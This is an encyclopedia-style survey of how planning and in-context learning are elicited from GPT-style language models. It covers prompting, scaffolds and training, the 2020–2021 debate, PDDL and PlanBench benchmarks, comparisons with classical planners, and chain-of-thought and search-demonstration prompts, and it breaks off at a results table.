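# Eliciting planning and learning from GPT-style language models

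## Language models, planning, learning and elicitation

A GPT-style language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then, in most cases, to follow instructions. GPT stands for "generative pretrained transformer", OpenAI's name for its models, though many other companies now build similar ones. Whether such a model succeeds at a task can depend on how the user asks. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it reaches with the best elicitation method known.

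This section concerns whether language models can plan a course of action and learn from the results of their own actions. This matters for judging what an AI system can do, because a clumsy test can miss an ability that a later user finds with a better prompt. It is also easy to credit a model with an ability when a helpful prompt or program did the hard part.

### From predicting text to reasoning at length

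A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. At a "temperature" of zero, the program always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks less probable ones, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

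Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a large body of text. Equivalently, it lowers the average of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct. As Kevin Lacker, an early tester of GPT-3, explained in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, the model only predicts what text comes next, so a user who wants answers must seed it with text that an answer would naturally follow. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model.

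*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) introduced GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights. Until then, the usual way to get a language model to do a task was fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that task. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the task in the context, which is all the text available to the model when it answers. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one worked example, and a few-shot prompt included as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot result was as good as any from fine-tuned models that also had no documents to consult.

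In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from examples or feedback in the context, with no change to the weights. Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples teach the model something new or only help it recognise a task it had met in training.

GPT-3 needed carefully worded prompts to give good results, and OpenAI tried to remove that need through training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors write good answers to prompts and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and a separate network learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning (training by reward) adjusted the language model to produce outputs that the network scored highly. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same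 size 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, so training improved the outputs considerably more than better prompting did.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) interprets training GPT-3 to follow instructions as "unlocking" abilities that the model already had but that were hard to elicit with prompts. Its argument is that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training, too little to teach the model much that was new. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because preference ratings measure which answers people like better and can't establish whether the model had a particular skill beforehand.

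Prompts can also elicit reasoning. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how worked examples that include the intermediate reasoning improve results on mathematical and commonsense problems, and how the phrase "Let's think step by step" alone can produce some of the same improvement. The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning trained the model o1 to use its chain of thought productively without special prompting. Models that learn in this way to work through a problem at length before answering are called reasoning models. GPT-3 is now several generations old. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026.

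### Three ways to draw out an ability

In a small example task, someone at home at 4:00 has to withdraw cash at the bank, collect a parcel at the post office, which charges a fee in cash, and buy groceries. The bank is 20 minutes from home and closes at 4:30. The post office is 10 minutes from home and 15 from the bank, and closes at 5:00. The supermarket is 5 minutes from home, 10 from the post office and 25 from the bank, and stays open all evening. Each stop takes 5 minutes. Only one of the six possible orders works: bank, post office, supermarket. The tempting order, nearest place first, fails because the person reaches the post office without cash for the fee.

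If a model is asked simply for the best order in which to visit several shops and gives a tempting but wrong answer, the easiest remedy is to change the prompt, the text that sets the task. The user can ask for the arrival time at every stop before the final answer, or include a solved example with different shops and opening hours. This doesn't change the model, so if it now gets the order right, the improvement came from the prompt.

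Another remedy is to build a scaffold, or harness, which is a program around the model that decides what text the model receives, stores its notes, runs its actions and calls it again. A scaffold for errands might include a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed plan is valid. The verifier steps through the errands in the proposed order, keeping track of the time. If it finds that there is no cash for the parcel, the scaffold reports this to the model and requests another order. This repeats until a plan passes. The success is then due to both the model and the program, and with only six orders to try, the program may contribute more than the model.

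The remaining option is to change the weights. Developers can fine-tune the model on thousands of afternoons labelled with the right order, or let it propose orders and reward the ones that pass the verifier. Afterwards, the plain question may be enough to get a correct order. But it is then unclear whether the training elicited an existing ability or created a new one, so training studies compare the trained model with the model before that training (also called the base model in this setting, even if it has had other training). In practice, people combine all three remedies, and products today commonly run a reasoning model inside a scaffold with a long prompt.

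### What an observer could test

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal, and choosing the early steps based on what the later ones require. For example, a person running errands might go to the bank first only because they have to pay for something at the next stop. This definition concerns behaviour, so testing whether a model plans doesn't require a theory of what happens inside the network.

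A language model that puts errands in the right order may be reciting rather than planning. People write "bank, post office, shops" often enough that a text predictor could reproduce that order. Changing the facts tests for this. If the post office accepts cards but closes at 4:15, and the bank stays open until 5:00, the post office has to come first, but a recited answer would still begin with the bank. One such change proves little, since a guess at the first stop is right one time in three. A serious test needs many variations, which is one reason researchers turned to formal planning problems that a computer can generate and check.

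Learning through interaction means improving at a task by acting, observing the results and changing what one does next. For example, a model could run the errands in a simulation, one afternoon after another, without being told the opening hours. If it finds the bank shut at 4:35 and goes there first on the following afternoons, it has learned from interaction.

Repeated guessing can look like learning. A model that picks an order at random each afternoon has a chance of $1 - (5/6)^6$, or about 67%, of hitting the good one at least once in six tries. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct pass@k. Here pass@1 is 17% and pass@6 is 67%, with no learning. A fair test of learning therefore compares the model's results with those from the same number of attempts without feedback, and checks whether its next action depends on the last result.

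### The debate of 2020 and 2021

Before GPT-3, people tested what a language model could do by fine-tuning it on a task and measuring its score. Most outsiders could only prompt GPT-3, not train it, and its output varied greatly with the wording of the prompt. A failure could therefore mean either that the model lacked the ability or that the prompt was bad. Arram Sabeti, who was publishing experiments with the model, wrote in *GPT-3* (2020) that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) stated this as a general rule: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In Gwern's experience, the great majority of GPT-3's failures went away after enough adjustments to the prompt and settings. The rule is useful for testers, but read strictly, it means that no failure could ever count against an ability, since some untried prompt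 always remains.

Gwern also had a reason to expect more abilities from bigger models. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that a network can at first predict text about sums by memorising examples, but the training text contains far too many sums to memorise, so eventually the most compact way to predict them all is to do the arithmetic. The same might be true of any ability for which the text contains enough evidence.

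"Developmental Stages of GPTs", a post by orthonormal published on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in July 2020, suggested that abilities might arrive in stages as GPT models grow, somewhat as they do in a child, and that causal inference and planning might be stages still to come. This was a conjecture about models that did not yet exist. Orthonormal also acknowledged that very good next-word prediction could look like planning. A model that accurately predicts how a competent person's errand list continues will produce a competent errand list, whether or not anything in the model weighs later steps against earlier ones. According to the post *stagewise development in neural networks*, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues found in 2024 that in-context learning emerges in discrete stages during training. This gives some support to the general idea of stages, but it concerns a different ability,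 and the course of training rather than the size of the model.

Marcus and Davis (2020) criticised GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review, after giving it short stories to continue. In one, someone with a cold absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model learns correlations between words and nothing about the world.

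They also anticipated the objection that different wording could produce the right answer. The model did answer the cranberry problem correctly when it was rewritten as a multiple-choice question about dangerous and safe mixtures. They responded that nobody can know in advance which wording will work, so the success is no use to anyone who doesn't already have the answer. This seems right as a point about reliability. The rewritten question also had only two options, so a blind guess would have been correct half the time.

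The examples are too weak to support their stronger conclusion. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, the full record that Marcus and Davis published alongside the article, contains 157 tests: 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They designed the problems to be hard and discarded those that AI Dungeon, a game running on a version of GPT-3, handled well, and they call the totals essentially meaningless. The record also includes a second run of the dining-table story, with the same model and prompt but sampled at a higher temperature. This time GPT-3 proposed taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success.

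Prompts that seemed to fix a weakness could also mislead. Lacker had found that GPT-3 answered absurd questions as if they made sense; *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* repeats his example, in which GPT-3 answered that the sun has one eye. Another user found that GPT-3 rejected many such questions when instructed to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and tried the prompt on questions that were odd but meaningful. GPT-3 rejected those as well, so its apparent ability to spot nonsense was at least partly a tendency to reject unusual questions.

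The most useful contribution came from nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, who doubted that larger models would become much smarter but still thought that testers were underrating them. nostalgebraist pointed out that a base model is trained to continue text by all sorts of people, including confused ones, so a wrong answer may be a perfectly good prediction. Testing whether a mouse can solve a maze involves putting food at the end. The equivalent for a language model is to train it on the task, or to train a small component that draws on it, so that it's clear what the tester wants.

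In the published results, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older model 500 times smaller, although BERT-Large had often trained on more examples. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that either the prompts were missing most of what GPT-3 could do or the extra size had added very little. A few-shot score also depends on both how well the model guesses the intended task and how well it can do that task, so a bigger model may score higher merely because it guesses better. If a person tries twenty prompts and keeps the best, the score reflects the person's prompting as well as the model's ability.

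The argument about planning relied mostly on anecdotes. Marcus and Davis graded each continuation by whether it seemed reasonable to them, which works well enough for their example about grape juice. But a plan for running errands can seem reasonable and still get someone to the bank after it closes.

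## How planning is tested, and how GPT models have scored

Testers can grade plans without relying on opinion if the task's rules are complete enough for a program to apply. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI, have been writing such tasks for decades. Most planning tests of language models use the simplest kind, the classical planning problem, in which the planner knows the whole starting situation, only the planner's actions change it, and each action has exactly one outcome.

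### What makes a plan valid

In a classical planning problem, a state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, and any fact outside the set is false. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can perform it. It also has a list of facts that it adds and a list of facts that it deletes. Performing action $a$ in state $s$ produces the new state

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

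An action changes the state by removing the facts it deletes and then adding new ones. The goal, like the state, is a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if every action's preconditions hold when it is applied and the final state contains every goal fact. *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early test of GPT-3 based on this definition.

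They set their tasks in Blocksworld, where a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table. The arm holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if it is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty |
| Put down x | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
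| Unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |
| Stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |

Suppose that C is on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The initial state contains six facts: C on A, A on table, B on table, C clear, B clear, hand empty. This plan works:

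1. Unstack C from A, which makes A clear.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No shorter plan exists, because C must come off A, B must move onto C, and A must move onto B, and each move takes two actions.

A planner might pursue the goals in the order given. Getting A onto B takes four actions: unstack C, put it down, pick up A and stack it on B. The arm must then take A off B to move B onto C, and put A back afterward, for a total of ten actions. Putting B on C first is no better, because C is still on A, which leaves A at the bottom of the pile. The six-action plan avoids both problems because its early moves take account of both goals.

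### PDDL, VAL and PlanBench

Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A domain file lists the kinds of facts and the actions. A separate problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. "Pick up" looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
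               (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

A verifier called VAL takes the two files and a proposed plan and applies the actions one by one. According to *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026), VAL also reports the first step that fails and its unmet preconditions. If a plan for the example began by picking up A, VAL would report that step 1 fails because A is not clear. VAL accepts any valid plan, so a model doesn't have to reproduce a particular answer.

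The 2022 test by Valmeekam and colleagues was the first version of PlanBench, which became a standard benchmark for planning in language models. One program generates random problems, and another turns them into English using a template for each fact and action. The prompt contains the rules, a few solved examples and a new problem. The software converts the model's answer back into formal actions and checks them. Some tasks require a valid plan or an optimal one. Others test whether the model can predict the effects of actions, recognise a reworded goal, reuse an old plan, replan after an unexpected change or generalise from example plans.

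GPT-3 and its instruction-following successor did very badly on problems that Valmeekam and colleagues considered easy for people. A program generated the problems and graded the answers, so the results were much better evidence than the earlier anecdotes, but the models might still have done better with a different prompt.

A model may also give a correct answer from memory, as with the errands, because Blocksworld appears throughout the planning literature. Obfuscated tasks address this by replacing meaningful names with unrelated words or random strings, so that "stack" might become "qxv7", while keeping the structure the same. The results of a classical planner, a conventional search program for such problems, don't change because it never uses the meaning of a name.

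In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the fact and action names disguised. The share of valid plans was 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0%, respectively. The shortest solution to each problem stayed the same, so the change in vocabulary caused the loss of 11 solved problems between the first and last conditions. The model still solved 16 problems with every name replaced, so the drop doesn't show that it only matched phrases. People would probably also make more mistakes when following rules about meaningless words, so success on an obfuscated task is more informative than failure.

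### From GPT-4 to o1

By 2024, when GPT-4o was released, models could solve many small problems. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 40 solvable tasks in plain English, covering five domains. When asked directly for a plan, GPT-4o solved 57.5% of them, and GPT-4o-mini solved 12.5%. Across the four models and six prompting methods they tried, 89% of the failed plans broke the rules by including an action whose preconditions did not hold, rather than following the rules but missing the goal.

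OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did better, but its results varied by type of problem. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, gave it 93 problems from five domains used in past planning competitions, and it solved 63.4%. It did well at stacking blocks and running an elevator, and badly at mixing drinks with limited equipment and tidying a cluttered house. Even models without special training for reasoning did well on the elevator problems, so Goebel and Zips suspected that the training data contained similar solutions. The classical planner Fast Downward failed on only two problems, both about tidying.

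The preview version of o1 had more trouble with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get a box permanently stuck. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model solved about 10–12% of the problems in a test by Valmeekam and co-workers.

### Frontier models against classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports the most thorough comparison. It uses 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Because the tasks are new, their solutions are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Some are also much larger than earlier test tasks. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, whereas those in PlanBench have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps.

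Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked its answer. The baselines were the classical planners LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, each with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is a common reference point, and the other two had both won tracks of the 2023 competition.

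| System | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Obfuscated tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is far too big to be chance, and Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning is the likely cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Scorpion Maidu by 11 tasks out of 360. With one attempt per task, that lead is too small to establish which is the better planner, but it shows that Gemini is competitive.

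Scores also differed widely between domains. GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where a worker collects spanners on the way to a gate and uses them to tighten nuts. The best classical planner solved 38. In Rovers, which involves coordinating vehicles that collect samples and send back data, GPT-5 solved 14 and LAMA solved 34. The language models did best where the same pattern of actions repeats many times. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator task, so length alone did not make it fail.

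Obfuscation reduced GPT-5's successes by about a quarter and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by about 6%. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that it often recognised four of the obfuscated domains from their structure alone, but never the other four. The four it recognised were Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport (delivering packages by vehicle) and Floortile (robots painting a floor), and it could have drawn on what it had learned about them in training.

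When the tasks were obfuscated, Gemini solved seven fewer in each group of domains, falling from 104 to 97 in the four it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen less in the domains it recognised. Gemini can evidently plan from unfamiliar rules, at least in domains of this kind.

GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. It lost 30 of its 73 successes in the domains that Gemini recognised, but only 23 of 132 in the others. GPT-5 may have relied on familiar names in the better-known domains, or small errors may be more likely to ruin a plan there. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

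Two qualifications apply to the whole comparison. First, classical planners need far less computing power. They run on a single processor core and typically need seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Second, Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, so the ten-action detour in the Blocksworld example would have counted as a success. They judged that classical planners still had a decisive advantage in optimal planning, where only a shortest plan counts.

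### Results for GPT-5.2 to GPT-6

Later GPT models have solved whole test sets. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in Blocksworld and all 48 in Grippers, where robots carry objects between rooms. The classical planner Fast Downward, limited to 300 seconds per problem, solved 13 in Blocksworld and 7 in Grippers, but the researchers deliberately picked problems that would strain classical planners. Both domains also have simple recipes that work at any size, which a general search program has to find or do without. In Blocksworld, one can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, as Gemini often did in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

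Sliding puzzles have no recipe for finding the shortest solution. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) tested recent models on 4×4 boards, some with fixed obstacles, following an earlier study of the smaller 8-puzzle. The prompt asked for a shortest solution, and the model had to write the complete list of moves in one response, without tools or feedback. The main test had 320 boards, with shortest solutions of 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves, and each model tried every board three times.

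Astra, from OpenAI's GPT-6 generation, solved the puzzle in all 960 attempts, as did two Claude models from Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 83.5% and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna in 60.0%. Illegal moves were no longer the main problem. Only 16 of Sol's 158 failures contained one, and the rest followed the rules but did not end at the goal. These puzzles differ from the tasks that GPT-4o struggled with, but the change in error type suggests that newer models are much better at keeping track of a state.

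Finding the shortest plan was much harder. Only 26.7% of Astra's plans were the shortest possible, and none of Sol's were. Astra used 8.3 unnecessary moves on average. On a separate set of boards with shortest solutions of 50 or 60 moves, Astra again solved every board but averaged 71 unnecessary moves, so its average solution was more than twice as long as the shortest possible.

Cheng and Ling also chose a convenient kind of board, one with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its destination. Many sliding puzzles require moving tiles away from their destinations for a while, so the perfect success rate may not extend to them. Astra's wasted moves are more striking because every board had a direct solution.

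Models can also contribute to optimal planning by writing part of a planner. In *LeanPlan* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote heuristics, which are functions that estimate how far a state is from the goal. A search program can guarantee a shortest plan if these estimates are never too high, and Sol supplied computer-checked proofs that they never are. With these heuristics, the planner solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 221. On three new, unpublished domains, it solved 67 tasks and Scorpion solved 51. The search program found the plans, so these results are evidence of Sol's ability to build parts of a planner, not its ability to plan unaided.

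### Where models still fail

Monti and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and two open reasoning models on a version of Sokoban reduced to a straight corridor, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The corridors ranged in length from 5 to 100, and the solution is always to repeat one move. They reported that performance declined once a puzzle needed more than about 25 moves, and interpreted this as a basic limit on planning ahead.

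There is nothing to choose, so the only hard part is working out how many moves to make. Monti and colleagues suggest that if a model has a small chance $p$ of losing count at each square, its chance of success over $\ell$ squares is roughly $(1-p)^\ell$. With $p$ at 2%, that gives 60% for 25 squares, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. In a second experiment, GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in PDDL for a classical planner to solve. It still failed often, mainly because its description did not match the map, which suggests trouble with reading and counting rather than a limit on planning. The researchers also capped the output at 32,768 tokens, and on long corridors the models often reached the cap while repeating themselves.

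Planning from pictures remains hard even for GPT-6 Astra. *MindTopo* (2026), by Ge, Liu and colleagues, tests models on five games, including rotating pipes until they connect, trapping a moving cat and untangling ropes. The model sees an image, chooses an action, sees the result and continues until it succeeds or runs out of steps. Astra succeeded in 49.8% of episodes, compared with 19.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.0% for GPT-5.5. The strongest model did worse than people even at the easier of the two difficulty levels.

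Some of this is probably a failure to read the pictures correctly. Astra correctly answered only 59.5% of MindTopo's questions about similar pictures, even though those required no actions. In one of the games, which is much like a sliding puzzle, the player rearranges lettered blocks using a single empty space. Astra won it 51% of the time. The rules and step limits differ from Cheng and Ling's, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that Astra plans better from a written board than from a picture.

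Carrying out a long plan in a changing world adds further problems. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra achieves very strong results in controlling simulated robots but has difficulty keeping track of progress across many subtasks. It can overlook changes it caused itself, such as a refrigerator it left open.

A planner should also detect when no plan exists. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten impossible tasks, such as a delivery to a city whose only truck they had removed. The models, all from around the time of GPT-4o, detected the impossibility in only 32 of 360 attempts and otherwise nearly always produced a plan or started acting. o1-preview identified 27% of the impossible Blocksworld problems in an earlier test that the researchers cite.

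Models' ability to recognize requests they can't complete has not always improved as much as their planning. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to plan complete sequences of tool calls, such as searches and calculations, for everyday requests. GPT-4o produced a correct plan for 19.5% of the requests and GPT-5 for 74.5%. When the researchers removed a tool that the task needed, GPT-4o declined 30% of the time and GPT-5 75%. But when the request lacked essential information, GPT-4o declined 39% of the time and GPT-5 40%. A language model graded these answers, not a verifier, so small differences mean little.

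Recognising an impossible goal may require a different skill from choosing the next action. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to 1,040 questions about planning problems and found that two abilities explained the scores better than one. The first is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second is judging which facts could ever become true, and which facts every valid plan must make true along the way. In the Blocksworld example, every valid plan must make "holding C" true, because no plan can succeed without lifting C off A.

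Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but did little for the second. Huang and colleagues tested only open models with up to 27 billion weights, so it isn't clear whether GPT-6 has the same weakness.

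## Prompts that ask for planning, and what written reasoning adds

Planning prompts differ in how much help they give the model. Some only state the problem, while others demonstrate a method or rewrite the rules in a special format. Prompts that give more help tend to produce higher scores, but they also make it harder to tell how much of the planning the model did.

### Bare requests, worked examples and "think step by step"

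The simplest prompt contains the rules, the starting situation and the goal, and asks for a plan. *Diversity of Thought Improves Reasoning Abilities of LLMs* (2023) uses such a prompt for Blocksworld. The prompt doesn't encourage the model to work anything out before naming the first action. In the earlier example, where the goal is A on B on C, a model could easily begin with "pick up A" even though C sits on A. A longer version of the prompt asks for a finite state machine and a search algorithm, which here means treating each arrangement of the blocks as a state and looking for a path between states. It also asks the model to describe the table and the hand after each action, and to check the final state against the goal.

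These instructions change what the model writes without adding facts about the problem. Once the model has written that C is on A, it should be less likely to continue with "pick up A".

Worked examples show the model the expected format and what a typical plan looks like, but the model can also copy features that don't matter. In *Algorithm of Thoughts*, Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2023) gave a later version of GPT-3 easy sums such as 11 − 2, preceded by correct sums that all had the same answer, such as 15 − 5 and 8 + 2. The more of these examples the prompt contained, the less likely the model was to answer the new sum correctly.

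The phrase "Let's think step by step" supplies neither examples nor a method. It only makes the model more likely to write some reasoning before the plan. A chain-of-thought prompt with worked examples goes further and shows what the reasoning should look like. For Blocksworld, one step of an example might read:

```
State: C is on A. A and B are on the table. The hand is empty.
Action: unstack C from A.
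Allowed because: C is clear, C is on A and the hand is empty.
New state: the hand holds C. A and B are on the table and clear.
```

A model that imitates this format has to write down each action's preconditions, so it may detect when one doesn't hold.

### What GPT-4 learned from a demonstration

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested how specific such a demonstration has to be, using 261 very easy Blocksworld problems. Every block starts on the table, and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The solution is to find the bottom block and add the others one by one, which takes two actions per added block. The goal stacks were 3 to 20 blocks high, while the examples in the prompts showed how to build stacks of two or three.

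| Prompt | What it adds to the problem | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | Nothing | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Step by step | The phrase "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Blocksworld examples | Solved problems of any kind, without reasoning | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Annotated examples | The state before and after each action, and why the action is allowed | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
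| Stacking examples | Solved stacking problems, without reasoning | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Blocksworld method | How to put every block on the table and then build any stacks | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Stacking method | How to build one stack from blocks on the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

A prompt written for exactly this class of problem raised the share GPT-4 solved from 3.8% to 59.3%. Prompts that would suit any planning task hardly helped. GPT-4 solved 10 problems without them, 13 with the step-by-step phrase, and 18 with the annotated examples.

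Even with the best prompts, accuracy fell as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. This is the main reason Stechly and colleagues call the improvement pattern matching. The procedure is the same for 20 blocks as for three, so a model that had learned it from the examples should be able to handle taller stacks. They found similar failures on other tasks. When GPT-4 Turbo had to join the last letters of a long list of words, chain-of-thought examples got it to use the right letters, but often in the wrong order or number. The model seemed to have learned the form of an answer from the examples, but not a reliable way to produce one.

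Some results in the table don't fit the claim that only very specific prompts help. The Blocksworld method applies to every Blocksworld problem, yet it raised GPT-4's score most of the way to its best, and Claude 3 Opus did better with it than with the narrower stacking method. But when Stechly and colleagues tested the method on the full range of Blocksworld problems, for which it was written, they found no meaningful improvement.

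Occasional errors could also explain the failure on tall stacks, even if the model has learned the procedure. If it got each action wrong 5% of the time, it would succeed on 81% of stacks of three, which take four actions, but only 14% of stacks of 20, which take 38.

Stechly and colleagues anticipated this objection and tested it with arithmetic. They had models simplify long nested expressions in which every operation used single-digit numbers and had a single-digit result. Every model tested got all 118 such operations right in isolation and still failed on long expressions, so Stechly and colleagues concluded that accumulating errors were not the cause. But each step also requires the model to find the innermost bracket, copy the rest of the expression correctly and keep its place, and the test of isolated operations didn't cover any of that. In another task, models tracked whether a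 coin was heads up after a series of flips, and GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed above 90% until there were 31 flips. Stechly and colleagues regard this task as little more than counting, but the result shows that a written procedure can sometimes carry over to much longer problems.

The results are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-5's elevator plan showed that some language models can write long, repetitive plans. The experimental design is still useful because it pairs small examples with progressively larger test problems.

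### Demonstrating a search

All the prompts in the table show a direct route to the solution. This is a poor model for problems where the solver has to try things and back out of dead ends. In *Algorithm of Thoughts*, Sel and colleagues therefore put the failed attempts into the examples as well. One of their test tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player has to combine four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. With 8, 6, 4 and 4, part of an example looks roughly like this:

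```
Try 8 - 6 = 2. Numbers left: 4, 4, 2.
   4 + 4 = 8. With 8 and 2 we get 10, 6, 16 or 4. No.
   4 x 4 = 16. With 16 and 2 we get 18, 14, 32 or 8. No.
   4 + 2 = 6. With 6 and 4 we get 6 x 4 = 24. Yes.
Answer: (4 + (8 - 6)) x 4
```

An ordinary chain-of-thought example would contain only the three operations that worked, so a model that imitates it has to guess the first operation correctly. If the model imitates the search instead, it can recover from a wrong first operation.

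On 100 games, GPT-4 succeeded 7.3% of the time when asked for the answer directly, 4.0% with chain-of-thought examples and 71% with Algorithm of Thoughts. The search examples in Algorithm of Thoughts led it to write about 1,000 tokens per game, compared with 46 for chain of thought, so some of the benefit might come from the extra length. Sel and colleagues also sampled 100 chains of thought per game and took the most common answer, which was correct only 9% of the time. Extra text without search therefore did little, although a majority vote would miss correct answers that appeared only occasionally.

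Some of the remaining failures happened after GPT-4 had found the solution. In 3% of games it kept searching, and in another 4% it made a mistake in writing the final expression. GPT-4 explored more before answering when the examples contained more failed attempts.

In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) applied the idea to planning benchmarks, in reply to researchers who had concluded that language models can't plan. They noticed that GPT-4 often lost track of the state during a long search and chose actions for an arrangement that no longer existed. Their version, AoT+, changes the examples in two ways. First, the examples regularly restate the current state under a numbered label, so the model can return to an earlier point without working it out again. Second, a program builds the example searches by randomly combining pieces of one successful attempt and four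 unsuccessful ones, always finishing with the steps that reach the goal.

| Task | Chain of thought | Algorithm of Thoughts | AoT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 35% | 45% | 82% |
| Logistics (deliveries by truck and plane) | 14% | 24% | 80% |

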